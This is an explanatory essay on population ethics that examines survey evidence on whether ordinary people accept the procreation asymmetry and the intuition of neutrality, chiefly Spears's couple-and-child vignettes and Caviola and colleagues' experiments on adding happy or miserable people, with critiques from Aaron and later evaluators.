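# Creating happy beings or helping existing ones: what experiments show about ordinary people's judgments

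## The claim about common sense and how a survey can test it

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. It bears on private choices, such as whether to have a child, and on public ones about population growth and the risk of human extinction. Much of it depends on whether a good life is worth adding to the world for its own sake. The philosopher Jan Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, gave the best-known answer: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call the second half of this the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

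Narveson's "we" may not have meant the public. Much later, he described his main point as one about utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much happiness as possible. In his view, that theory committed nobody to making happy people. Other philosophers made the claim about ordinary opinion. In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), Jeff McMahan named a pair of claims "the Asymmetry". The first is that if a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create it. The second is that if a life would be worth living, that gives "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create it. He wrote that the pair matches common sense. He later attributed this view to "most of us" in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009), and to most people, or at least most secular Westerners, in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou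 Shalt Kill?* (2024). McMahan himself thinks there is some reason to create a good life, but a weaker one.

In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Johann Frick likewise holds that many people find the asymmetry highly plausible, including some who have argued against it in print. He also borrows indirect evidence from the philosopher John Broome. Safer roads save people who go on to have descendants, whose total welfare would far exceed that of the people saved, yet nobody who judges the value of road safety counts the descendants' welfare. This suggests that people accept the asymmetry, but planners leave out most long-term effects, including bad ones.

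How many people share the intuition matters because the case for the asymmetry relies on it. The asymmetry has proved hard to derive from anything more basic, and McMahan points to one obstacle. Every life contains some suffering, so if the bad things in a future life count against creating it and the good things count for nothing, then having even a very happy child needs a justification from outside that child's life. A defender therefore has to let the good things in a life cancel the bad ones, while denying that any surplus of good gives a reason to create it. McMahan finds this strikingly ad hoc and admits that he has no justification for it.

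Frick still defends the asymmetry, and says that in one sense he needs no knock-down argument against its opponents because people find it so plausible. (He also has a theoretical reason, because rejecting neutrality could lead to the conclusion that enough lives barely worth living would make up for a loss to people who are very well off.) In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019), the economist Dean Spears quotes the philosopher Melinda Roberts making a similar point, that further efforts to defend the asymmetry make no sense if we do not find it highly intuitive.

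Philosophers also use the intuition to test whole theories. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) examines theories on which whether an act is right depends on whether the agent performs it. It imagines Wilma, who would be somewhat happier with a child than without one, but whose child would be miserable unless she first took a costly cure. If she stays childless, these theories count only her welfare, and she acts wrongly because she would have been better off with the miserable child. If she has the miserable child, she wrongs the child. Her only permissible option is to pay for the cure and have a happy child, although this leaves her worse off than staying childless would. Campbell and Kaczmarek reject the theories because this verdict conflicts with the asymmetry.

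A survey can test how many people find the asymmetry attractive, which philosophers dispute, but it cannot refute the asymmetry itself, since most people could be wrong. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2016) denies that the asymmetry is part of common sense. He argues that people find it attractive at first because they confuse it with more plausible ideas, and drop it once they see the difference. Spears found that few of his respondents held the strict form. But Chappell's claim is about "mature" common sense, and a five-minute questionnaire mostly records opinions that people have not yet thought through.

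### A worked example

Take a world of ten people, each living at welfare +50. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. The total is 500 and the average 50. Now consider three changes:

- Option H helps the ten people and raises each of them to +55. The total becomes 550 and the average 55.
- Option C creates two more people at +50 and leaves the ten as they were. The total becomes 600 and the average stays at 50.
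- Option S adds one person who suffers, at -50. The total falls to 450 and the average to about 41.

Totalism is the view that a population is better the greater its sum of welfare. It ranks C first, then H, then the starting world, then S. Averagism, which judges populations by welfare per person, ranks H first and S last, with C tied with the starting world. C ties only because the two newcomers' welfare equals the existing average. If they had lived at +60, C would have raised the average to about 52, and at +40 it would have lowered it to about 48. An averagist and a believer in neutrality can therefore give the same answer about C for different reasons, and a survey has to vary the newcomers' welfare to tell them apart.

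A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. H is better for ten people. Whether C is better for anyone depends on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. If it cannot, C benefits nobody and neutrality follows. But the same reasoning leaves no objection to S, because the miserable newcomer is no worse off than if she had never existed. McMahan raised this problem for Narveson's theory, which could explain why we need not create happy people but had trouble explaining why we should not create miserable ones. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, a set of nine psychological experiments, mention that the view could be repaired by holding that coming into existence can make a person worse off, if her life is bad, but never better off, which yields the asymmetry.

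On the strict asymmetry, C is neutral and S is bad. On the weak asymmetry, C is good, but the newcomers' happiness counts for less than an equal gain to someone who already exists. If it counts *w* times as much, where *w* is a fraction, C is worth 2 × 50 × *w* = 100*w* and H is worth 10 × 5 = 50, so the two tie at *w* = ½. Someone who sets *w* at 0.3 prefers H and someone who sets it at 0.8 prefers C, but both think C is better than the starting world.

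| View | C against the start | S against the start | H against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | better | worse | C better |
| Averagism | equally good | worse | H better |
| Person-affecting view (existence not comparable with never existing) | neither better nor worse | neither better nor worse | H better |
| Strict asymmetry | neither better nor worse | worse | H better, if C is level with the start |
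| Weak asymmetry | better | worse | depends on *w* |

If "neither better nor worse" meant "exactly as good", then C would be exactly as good as the starting world, and so would a version of C in which the newcomers live at +60. The two versions would therefore be equally good, although the second is better for both newcomers and worse for nobody. Spears cites Broome for the general result that any complete and consistent ranking which also respects such improvements must take into account how well possible people would live, even when they would all live very well. A defender of neutrality has to mean something looser than equality, or give up one of the usual rules for ranking outcomes.

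### Three questions that surveys can run together

Researchers can ask three different questions about adding a happy being. The first is whether it is good at all, which compares C with the starting world. The second is whether it is as good as adding a miserable being is bad, which compares one newcomer at +50 with one at -50. The third is whether it outweighs helping someone who exists, and only this question directly compares creating with helping (C with H).

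An answer to one of these questions settles less about the others than it seems to. A respondent might think a new life at +50 is exactly as good as a new life at -50 is bad, and so reject both forms of the asymmetry between happiness and misery. She may also think that gains to existing people count three times as much as gains to new ones. For her, H is then worth 150 and C only 100, so she would help the ten. Even if a survey found perfect symmetry between adding happy lives and adding miserable ones, it would not show that people want to create happy beings when the same resources could help existing ones.

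The label "weak asymmetry" covers two comparisons. Chappell uses it for the thesis that we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. In Frick's version, the reason to create a good life is also weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists. Someone could accept the second comparison and reject the first. In *Adding Happy People*, Theron Pummer (2016) argues that adding happiness is good to some extent wherever it is placed, and that the reason to create trillions of happy lives is about as strong as the reason to prevent trillions of miserable ones. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it may still matter whether the happiness goes to someone who already exists.

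Chappell discusses a case from Roberts in which helping an existing person competes directly with creating a new one. Ann exists, and her quality of life is near zero. You can either raise her welfare greatly for several decades or create a new person, Ben, who would live at that higher level for about as long. Roberts thinks that even people unmoved by the asymmetry will feel that Ann comes first. Chappell agrees, but denies that Ben must therefore count for nothing. He suggests that we may favour Ann because she is badly off, and he finds the answer less clear when he replaces her with Annabelle, who is already doing very well. Or we may be partial to people who will exist whatever we choose, in which case Ben's welfare counts for less. He doubts that concern for average welfare explains the case, since one person more or less hardly changes the average in a large population, and helping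 Ann seems no less important there.

If the existing people in a survey vignette are poor or ill, respondents may choose to help them mainly because they are badly off, rather than because they already exist. The ten people in the worked example start at +50 to avoid this problem.

### Value judgments and action judgments

A value judgment is about which outcome is better, whoever brings it about, while an action judgment is about what someone should, may or would do. The asymmetry can be stated as either kind of judgment, and Frick distinguishes the two versions. One is about our moral reasons to create or not to create a person, and the other is about whether the world goes better or worse. He derives the version about value from the version about reasons, while many of his opponents would do the reverse.

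The difference matters because people's verdicts on parents are poor evidence about what they value. Broome describes a couple who stay childless because they expect a better life that way, although their child's life would have been good. Few people would say the couple act wrongly. Broome also claims that we see no reason at all for them to have the child, not even one that their own interests outweigh. Chappell agrees that the couple do nothing wrong but rejects this explanation. He points out that nobody has to give everything they own to the global poor, but it does not follow that helping the poor does no good. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, which would explain why there is no duty to have children even if happy children make the world better.

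To remove the burden, Chappell invents a case in which a colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant, unreachable realm unless you pick and eat a certain apple. He thinks you clearly have reason to leave the apple alone. So asking people only whether the childless couple act wrongly could not decide between his view and Broome's. A survey would need questions about reasons, like Spears's, or about which world is better, like most of those in Caviola and colleagues.

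The word "reason" is also ambiguous. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* sets out one reading of the asymmetry, on which a possible child's happiness never makes creating the child obligatory but may still make it praiseworthy. A respondent who ticks "counts in favour" of creating the child has not contradicted that reading.

### How the surveys work

Most of these studies give respondents a short invented case, called a vignette, and ask for a judgment on it. Spears explains that economists who study moral opinion this way prefer a concrete story to an abstract principle, and that they do not pay for particular answers because they want to learn what people think is right rather than predict behaviour. Some studies show each respondent both the happy and the miserable case. Others split the sample and show each person only one, so that an answer about one case cannot influence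 an answer about the other. The term "lay intuition" here means the judgment that a person without philosophical training reports when shown a case.

The "ordinary people" in this literature usually come from online panels, and they are often Americans who answer questionnaires for small sums. Spears recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Caviola and colleagues used it for eight of their nine experiments and Prolific, a similar service, for the other. They recruited Americans with a record of approved work and, in the studies for which they report the fee, paid 35 or 40 cents.

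Researchers then exclude some respondents. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded 55 of 529 recruits for failing attention or comprehension questions. In his first study, Spears excluded the 10.1% of respondents who gave answers he considered perverse, such as that a good life would count against having the child. His rule is riskier because it removes people for their opinions, though most readers will doubt that many of these respondents meant their answers.

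Participants often answer on a rating scale with a midpoint. On the seven-point scale that Caviola and colleagues use for added people, 1 means "much worse", 4 "equally good" and 7 "much better". A believer in neutrality would presumably choose 4, but so might an averagist in a case like option C, or someone who finds the question baffling but has to answer.

The usual analysis tests whether the mean rating differs from 4, the neutral rating, by more than chance would produce. But a mean can mislead about how many people hold a view. The mean is 5 if everyone answers 5, but also if two thirds answer 4 and one third answer 7, in which case most of the sample is neutral. When Caviola and colleagues asked what percentage of a population must be happy for its existence to be good overall, with happiness and suffering equally intense, the mean answer was about 62%, while the most common answer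 was 51%. Reporting the share of respondents who hold each view avoids this problem, but it counts people who think a happy life counts slightly in favour of creating it together with people who think it counts enormously.

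## Should a couple have another child? Spears's survey on the asymmetry

Spears ran what he believed to be the first survey on the asymmetry. He collected the first answers in autumn 2014. *Economics and Philosophy* published the paper online in 2019 and in print in 2020.

Respondents imagined a couple with two children and a happy family. The woman is not pregnant, and the couple see reasons for and against conceiving a third child and are undecided. Respondents then considered seven facts that the couple might somehow learn. Two of these tested the asymmetry. One was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and the other was that the child would have an especially bad and unhappy life, not worth living. The remaining five were meant to help respondents get used to an odd task. They included a large inheritance, a talent for sport, and the fact that both parents are doctors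 who would have to take time off from saving lives.

For each fact, respondents said whether it was an ethical reason for having the child, an ethical reason against, or ethically irrelevant. According to the instructions, a fact could count without settling the matter. A respondent could therefore say that the child's happiness counts in favour and still think the couple are free to stop at two, which avoids the problem with Broome's example of the childless couple.

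Spears asked one group about all seven facts (Study 1a). He asked a second group (Study 1b) about only the happy life and the miserable life, and replaced the three answers with a nine-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favour", with "irrelevant" in the middle. The two groups gave very similar answers.

| Which lives count morally | Study 1a (232 people) | Study 1b (186 people) |
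|---|---|---|
| Both the happy and the miserable life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the miserable life (strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the happy life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Spears calls the answer in the first row "utilitarian", a term he uses broadly to cover totalism, averagism and several other theories. He also reports that the strict asymmetry was not significantly more common than the view that neither life matters. That fits Study 1a, where 29 people chose the strict asymmetry and 20 chose the view that neither life matters. It fits Study 1b less well, where the numbers were 28 and 13, because chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

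The exclusions in Study 1a do not explain the main result. Spears seems to have excluded about 26 people for perverse answers. If they had stayed in, the share who count both lives would have been about 67%, still a large majority. A few of them may have thought it wrong to have any child and ticked "against" every time. But if most were inattentive, about 21 other inattentive people probably stayed in the sample, because a person who clicks at random has a five in nine chance of giving at least one perverse answer about the two lives. These 21 would be spread evenly over the four rows of the table. Without them, the share who count both lives would rise to about 79%, and the share who show the strict asymmetry would fall to about 11%.

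Study 1b also measured how strongly people felt, which the table does not show. For each respondent, Spears subtracted the weight given to the happy life from the weight given to the miserable one. The difference should average zero if people treat the two alike, and he takes the actual results to suggest that some respondents hold the weak asymmetry. We can't easily be sure of this when lives are described only in words, because a respondent may picture the miserable life as further from neutral than the happy one.

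Women in Study 1a gave answers that fit the strict asymmetry more often than men did (17% against 7%). Spears did not design the study to explain this difference, but he suggests that men may underrate the burdens of bearing and raising children, and that the politics of abortion may have influenced some answers. If either suggestion is right, some people were considering more than whether the child's happiness counts by itself.

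### When each person judges only one life

In early 2015 Spears tried another design (Study 2). He told each respondent that the third child would certainly live at a single, randomly chosen step on a ladder, where 0 is the worst possible life and 10 the best. The ladder also addressed the worry that some people in Study 1 might have read "a good life" as merely "not a bad life".

Each step up the ladder raised the share who counted the child's life as a reason to have the child by about 5 percentage points, and lowered the share who counted it as a reason against by about 9. Even among good lives, support was higher at steps 8 to 10 than at steps 6 and 7. Under the strict asymmetry, a life at 9 gives no more reason to have the child than a life at 7, so Spears takes the rise as strong evidence against it. But the rise shows only that some people reject the strict view. If half the respondents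 held it and the other half were totalists, average support would still rise.

Support also stayed fairly low. The philosopher Jonas Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, read the values off the graphs and found that only about 47% counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child. The straight line that Spears fitted to the full sample gives about 53%. In Study 1, 79% (Study 1a) and 78% (Study 1b) counted the happy life in favour. These figures are higher than the 74% in the table because they include everyone who counted the happy life, whatever they said about the miserable one. So a change of design moved roughly a quarter to a third of respondents away from saying that a happy life counts in favour.

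Aaron points out that Spears does not discuss this drop. Perhaps the chance to compare the two lives pushed the figure up in Study 1. But in Study 1a, about 76% of the people who saw the happy life first still counted it in favour, so comparison is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The description may matter too, since a life "full of very much joy" is more vivid than a life at step 10.

A third difference, which seems at least as important, is that the "irrelevant" answer in Study 2 added that the fact might still matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality. Study 1a did not include this addition. For a respondent who thought that a happy child would be lovely for the couple but not a moral matter, "irrelevant" was the obvious answer in Study 2, but the same respondent might well have ticked "in favour" in Study 1a. If this explains the drop, Study 2 is the better measure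 of what people see as a moral reason. Spears did not vary the wording by itself, so his data cannot show whether it does.

Nobody in Study 2 judged both kinds of life, so its data can only set limits on how many people hold the strict asymmetry. On the fitted lines, about 75% counted the worst life against having the child and about 53% counted the best life in favour. If the randomly formed groups were alike, at least 22% of people would count the worst life against and not count the best life in favour, and as many as 47% might. Careless answers make these figures less reliable, and 187 of the 426 respondents failed a memory check on the step they had seen or on whether the woman was pregnant. Among those who passed, the minimum is slightly higher, at about 27%. The 12.5% and 15.1% from Study 1 therefore look too low as estimates for this version of the question.

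### Does reflection weaken the asymmetry?

Second, Spears expected the asymmetry to behave like a quick emotional response, which people would give up when they thought harder. He drew on the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account of moral judgment, which distinguishes fast, automatic and emotional processes from slow, controlled reasoning. According to Greene, the automatic processes mainly support deontological judgments, such as that it is wrong to kill one person even to save five, while controlled reasoning mainly supports judgments based on the best overall consequences.

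He measured reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each of its three arithmetical questions has a tempting wrong answer. The first asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. The second asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, not the tempting 100. The third asks how long a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day takes to cover half a lake, if it covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is 47 days, not 24.

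In Study 1, Spears also varied which of the two lives people saw first. He reasoned that seeing the miserable life first would nudge people to reflect, because they would compare the two lives before judging the happy one. In Study 1a, 79.5% of people who saw the miserable life first counted both lives, compared with 67.6% of those who saw the happy life first. The share of people who showed the strict asymmetry rose from about 10% to 15% when the happy life came first, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

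The order mainly affected people who did badly on the test. In Study 1a, Spears estimates that it changed the share who counted both lives by about 27 percentage points among people with no correct answers and by about 2 among people with three. He reads this as a sign that some people feel drawn to the asymmetry but overcome it when they reflect.

In the same estimates, the share of people who counted both lives was about 7 percentage points lower for each additional correct answer on the test among those who saw the miserable life first, and about 2 points higher among those who saw the happy life first. So the more reflective respondents were less swayed by the order, but they were not in general more likely to reject the asymmetry. This makes it hard to accept Spears's later summary that people who solved the arithmetic were more likely to reject it, at least for Study 1a.

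A correlation would not show much about the effect of reflection anyway, because people who do well on the test may also differ in schooling, numeracy or patience with questionnaires, any of which could influence their moral answers. Spears addressed this problem in Study 2 by randomly assigning people to take the test before or after the question about the child. If taking the test makes people more reflective, a difference between the groups would be an effect of reflection. Support for having the child did rise more steeply with welfare among people who took the test first. At the top of the ladder, Aaron reads the two shares as about 56% and 38%. But the difference in steepness was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.077), and neither was the corresponding result in Study 1b (*p* = 0.075).

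Later work has also cast doubt on the method. Spears took it from *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), which reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after taking the test. The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies lists two attempts to reproduce the finding, both unsuccessful. One possible reason is that doing the test's three sums does not make people more reflective.

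Correlations between test scores and utilitarian answers have held up better, according to Gouiran and Cova (2024) in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, but high scorers are only more likely to call it *permissible* to sacrifice one person for several, not obligatory. In two studies of 455 and 428 people, they found that reflective people judge minor wrongs more leniently in general, which helps explain the correlation. Spears asked about reasons rather than permission, so this explanation does not directly apply to his survey, but it does weaken the case for the general pattern he thought his results fit. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

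Spears acknowledges that even if reflection weakens the asymmetry, it takes a further premise to conclude that the asymmetry is mistaken. He offers Greene's principle that we should trust automatic judgments less when evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for a problem. Decisions that change the size of the world's population, or the risk of human extinction, plausibly fit that description. It is less clear that a couple's decision about a third child does, since people have always made such decisions, though without knowing in advance how happy the child would be.

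### Aaron's objections

Aaron challenges the main result but not the claim about reflection. He calls the study internally invalid, meaning that the answers do not measure what Spears says they do. The asymmetry is about whether a child's happiness is *in itself* a reason to create the child, and Aaron thinks that respondents had several other reasons for ticking "in favour".

One possible explanation is that a happy child would probably bring joy to her parents and siblings, and the original question did not tell respondents to ignore benefits to other people. Spears had already tried to rule this out in Study 3, run in January 2018 with 264 people. He repeated the ladder question and told half of them that the parents, their other children and everyone else except the baby would be just as well off either way. The statement made no detectable difference. By Aaron's reading of the graphs,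 support for the best possible life was a little higher with the statement (53%) than without it (41%), but each group had only about a dozen people, so that gap means little.

Aaron objects that respondents were judging what should matter for the couple's decision, but the statement did not say that the *parents* knew everyone would be equally well off. If a doctor is convinced that a drug will cure her patient, we may feel that she has a reason to give it, even if it will in fact do nothing. Similarly, respondents may have thought the parents had a reason to have the child because the parents would expect a happy child to brighten the family. Aaron also objects that Spears tried the statement only in the ladder version, where support was lower to begin with.

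The second complaint is more useful, because benefits to the family could still have inflated the 79% in Study 1a. The test was also small, and its margin of error is wide enough that the "all else equal" statement could have halved the rise in support from one step of the ladder to the next. But if benefits to the family were the main reason for the answers, we would expect support to fall when Spears removed them, and there is no sign that it did. Study 3 therefore partly answers this objection, though the statement doesn't answer any of Aaron's others.

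Aaron also argues that the couple may be undecided because they fear that the child will be seriously ill or unhappy. News that she will be very happy is surely relevant to their decision because it removes this fear, but removing a reason against having a child is different from adding a reason to have one. Respondents could not express this difference with the three answers available. The Study 3 statement does not help, because it concerns everyone except the child.

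The ladder results give Spears a partial defence. A couple who learn that their child will live at step 7 already know that she will not be miserable, but people were more willing to count a life at step 9 as a reason to have the child than a life at step 7. Aaron could respond that each higher step rules out a few more illnesses and disappointments. That seems a strained account of the difference between a good life and a great one, but the data are consistent with it.

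The most philosophical objection concerns what Aaron calls "mere dampeners", considerations that weaken the reasons against an act without being reasons in favour of it. He takes the idea from Frick, and it is meant to solve McMahan's problem about the suffering that every life contains. Aaron compares a dampener to a shock absorber, which softens a jolt without removing its cause. In the survey, the couple might know that the child will sometimes be ill, or worry that they will neglect a duty to look after their other children personally. The child's joy could weaken these reasons against having the child. A respondent who felt this would probably have ticked "in favour", even though her view is consistent with the strict asymmetry. Holding everyone's welfare fixed does not remove the problem, because a parent can worry about neglecting a duty even when nobody ends up worse off.

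Tamras (2025), in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, describes a related possibility, that a child's welfare gives no reason by itself to have her but can strengthen or weaken other reasons for doing so. In Spears's vignette, the couple already have some other reasons to have a child. A respondent who thought the child's happiness strengthened those reasons would again have ticked "in favour".

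Lastly, Aaron observes that Spears did not separate out religious motives for having children and reported little about his respondents' beliefs. This is the weakest objection. Someone who favours having children for religious reasons should favour a child at step 4 as well as one at step 10, but almost no respondents counted a life near the bottom of the ladder as a reason to have the child, and support grew with the child's welfare.

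### Spears's reply

In *Reply to Aaron*, published in the same issue of the journal, Spears (2022) concedes that no questionnaire is perfect and that the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible at first sight is almost certainly not a number in his paper. He would welcome experiments that test Aaron's explanations. But he asks whether the asymmetry can be an intuition, which is supposed to come before theory, if isolating it takes so much philosophical sophistication.

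This has some force against the point about dampeners, which few respondents would put into words. However, Aaron's argument does not require them to know the distinction, only that some had a vague sense that a happy child makes the decision easier and chose "in favour" as the nearest available answer. Aaron also doubts that adding more answers to the questionnaire would solve the problem, because people may not know where their sense of "more reason" comes from.

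Spears also argues that the exact share of people who find the asymmetry intuitive does not matter much. Whether it is a quarter, a half or three quarters, he says, support is partial and depends on how one asks. He thinks such an intuition cannot outweigh the basic principles of rational choice and welfare economics with which it conflicts. This may be right as an argument about whether the asymmetry is true. But his original question was how widespread the intuition is, and the share matters a great deal for that, because if it were three quarters, McMahan would have been correct about what most people think.

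Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey that addresses Aaron's objections. The simplest change would be to leave out the undecided parents, along with their worries, their duties and their other children. Caviola and colleagues did this when they asked people to compare a world with the same world plus one more person.

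## Adding one happy or one miserable person to a world

Caviola and colleagues told respondents only how many people a world contained and how happy they were, then asked whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. Most of Aaron's objections to Spears don't apply here because the scenario doesn't involve a couple.

Caviola and colleagues tested the effect of adding one happy or one miserable person in two of their nine experiments, Studies 2a and 2b. The other seven were about what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be good, and whether people care more about total or average happiness. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, probably by mistake, since the samples in the article add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions. The abstract of an April 2021 preprint gives 4,374, which is the sum of the article's samples without Study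 2b.

### One more person among a million

For Study 2a, the team recruited 162 people and excluded five. The respondents first read about a happiness scale that runs from -100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with 0 feeling neither good nor bad. They then imagined a world of one million people, all at 0.

Each respondent rated how much better or worse this world would be in "overall value" if one person were added, on the seven-point scale where 4 means "equally good". They first rated adding a person at 0, then a person at +100 and a person at -100, in random order and on separate pages.

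On average, adding a happy person scored 5.06 and adding a miserable person scored 3.08, both significantly different from 4. Adding a neutral person scored 4.23, which the researchers interpreted as a weak general preference for adding a person, even one with a happiness level of 0.

Caviola and colleagues had expected respondents to give misery more weight than happiness, because respondents in their earlier experiments had called a population good overall only when it had more happy people than unhappy ones. To compare the two ratings, they subtracted the miserable newcomer's score from 8, so that a score one point below the midpoint became one point above it. This turned the average of 3.08 into 4.92. If respondents gave misery more weight, the reversed average should have been higher than the happy newcomer's 5.06. It was 0.14 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant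 (*p* = .22).

### An empty world and a full one

The team then wondered whether one million people was an unusually small population, and whether seeing both newcomers had influenced the answers. For Study 2b, they recruited 402 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 369. Each respondent imagined either an empty world or a world of ten billion people at 0, and rated either a happy or a miserable newcomer, followed this time by the neutral one.

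| World before the addition | Newcomer at -100 | Newcomer at 0 | Newcomer at +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million people at 0 (Study 2a) | 3.08 | 4.23 | 5.06 |
| Nobody (Study 2b) | 2.38 | 4.25 | 5.64 |
| Ten billion people at 0 (Study 2b) | 3.14 | 4.04 | 4.74 |

Ratings were again above the midpoint of 4 for adding a happy person and about equally far below it for adding a miserable one. But both ratings were roughly twice as far from the midpoint in the empty world as in the full one.

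A totalist should give the same answer about both worlds, since the happy newcomer adds 100 units of happiness to either. An averagist should give different answers, because the newcomer makes the average +100 in the empty world but raises it only from 0 to about 0.00000001 in the full one. Caviola and colleagues therefore suggest that some concern for the average explains the difference in people's answers.

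Averagism probably doesn't fully explain these ratings. A strict averagist would call the change in the full world an improvement, but one so tiny that 4 would be the natural answer, and the mean was 4.74. Perhaps some respondents were totalists and others averagists. Or they may have rated the change in proportion to the size of the world, because one life in ten billion seems like very little. People judged rescues in a similar way in an experiment that the team cites, where they preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. Respondents may also have thought that each extra life is worth less the more people there already are, a view that some philosophers have defended.

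### Do people reject neutrality?

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people do not endorse the intuition of neutrality. The respondents did not endorse it on average, but it is hard to tell from averages how many of them were neutral.

The article doesn't break down the answers, although the team has put the data online. The means and standard deviations (which measure how spread out the answers were) limit what the breakdown could be. At least about 53% of respondents in Study 2a, and at least two thirds in the empty world of Study 2b, must have rated the happy newcomer above 4. In the full world the minimum is only about a third, so as many as two thirds may have thought that a blissful newcomer made the world no better. The true share is probably well below two thirds, because it could be that high only if almost nobody chose 5. Still, the full world is the one most like ours, and the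 published figures don't show that most people rejected neutrality there.

The same worry came up in 2025, when The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the article. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised its clear tests but thought some of the results seemed contradictory. An anonymous second evaluator, in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (Evaluator 2, 2025), valued the data but thought the utilitarian framework left out much of what makes a human life go well. In extracts David Reinstein posted with his own summary, the second evaluator also calls it a fallacy to average the views of people who disagree and then report what "people believe".

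Average ratings can hide what individuals think. For example, one respondent might give the happy newcomer a 4 and the miserable one a 2, which is the strict asymmetry. Another might give them a 6 and a 4 because she thinks that only happy lives count. Their average ratings, 5 and 3, look perfectly symmetric, though neither respondent believes in symmetry. These samples could therefore include a minority who hold the strict asymmetry, as Spears's survey did.

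The second evaluator also worries that people with no experience of choosing between populations may simply report what seems appropriate to say. The evaluator notes that this would affect every version of the question alike, so it casts doubt on the level of the ratings but not on the differences between them. The differences also count against neutrality. If people thought a good life added nothing, the newcomer at +100 should have scored about the same as the newcomer at 0, but she scored between 0.7 and 1.4 points higher in all three worlds.

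Respondents may also have been thinking about everyone else. A blissful newcomer might cheer up her neighbours, and a tormented one would need care. The question did not tell respondents to ignore such effects, and Aaron made much the same complaint about Spears. Here the empty world helps, because it contains nobody else to benefit or burden, and the ratings there were further from the midpoint, not closer to it. Someone might reply that people just like the idea of an empty world having a person in it. But a person at 0 would satisfy that wish, and she scored only 4.25, so most of the 5.64 must come from the newcomer's happiness. (Some respondents may still have imagined her as the start of a larger population.)

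Others may have found the question meaningless and picked a number only because they had to. Study 2b offered an option for people who did not know or to whom the question made no sense. Only seven people, under 2% of the sample, chose it, which suggests that few were confused. But a careful defender of neutrality may think that the two worlds can't be ranked and yet are not equally good. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that a person can hold this view without finding the question meaningless. Such a person had no suitable answer, and 4 was probably the nearest.

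The newcomers were also extreme. Neutrality is a claim about good lives in general, but the only good life in either study was the best imaginable. A respondent who thinks that adding a perfectly blissful life improves the world, but adding an ordinary happy one doesn't, would have given a high rating. So would someone who judges a world by its average happiness, because everyone else was at 0 and the happy newcomer always raised the average. The team acknowledges this limit and says that people might have responded differently to newcomers at or below the existing average.

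### More options on the table

Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. According to the extracts Reinstein posted, Bruers expects people's views to depend strongly on which populations they can choose from. He thinks they may be more attracted to the asymmetry when it helps them avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

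Three worlds show how this might happen:

- World A has one million people at +100.
- World B has the same million people at +100, plus 199 million others at +1.
- World Z has 200 million people at +2.

If only A and B are available, B may look better because it harms nobody and every extra life is slightly good. But Z looks better than B, with a higher total (400 million against 299 million), a higher average (2 against about 1.5) and no inequality. Anyone who prefers B to A and Z to B therefore seems committed to preferring Z to A, even though every life in Z is barely worth living. A respondent who sees all three worlds might avoid this conclusion by denying that the extra people make B better than A.

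Bruers wants a survey to test whether people change their ranking of two populations when a third becomes available, and when they learn what their answers imply. If they did, the ratings in Studies 2a and 2b would be first reactions rather than settled opinions. However, his example relies on lives just above 0, and the studies added people at +100. Someone could consistently favor adding anyone at +100 and oppose adding anyone at +1. His objection is therefore stronger against the general claim that people reject neutrality than against the answers these respondents gave.

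### No cost to anyone

Neither study required the existing people to give up anything for the new person. In terms of the earlier example, respondents compared option C (creating two more happy people) with leaving things as they were, but never with option H (helping the ten who exist). Their answers therefore don't show whether they would prefer C or H.

The answers are also value judgments, and people might judge actions differently. Caviola and colleagues point out that someone could give symmetrical ratings and still think that creating a miserable person is forbidden, while creating a happy one is admirable but not required.

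### Does misery count for no more than happiness?

The philosopher William MacAskill has brought the symmetry between the two ratings to a wider audience. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* quotes him as writing that respondents were "just as positive" about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one, but the evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests.

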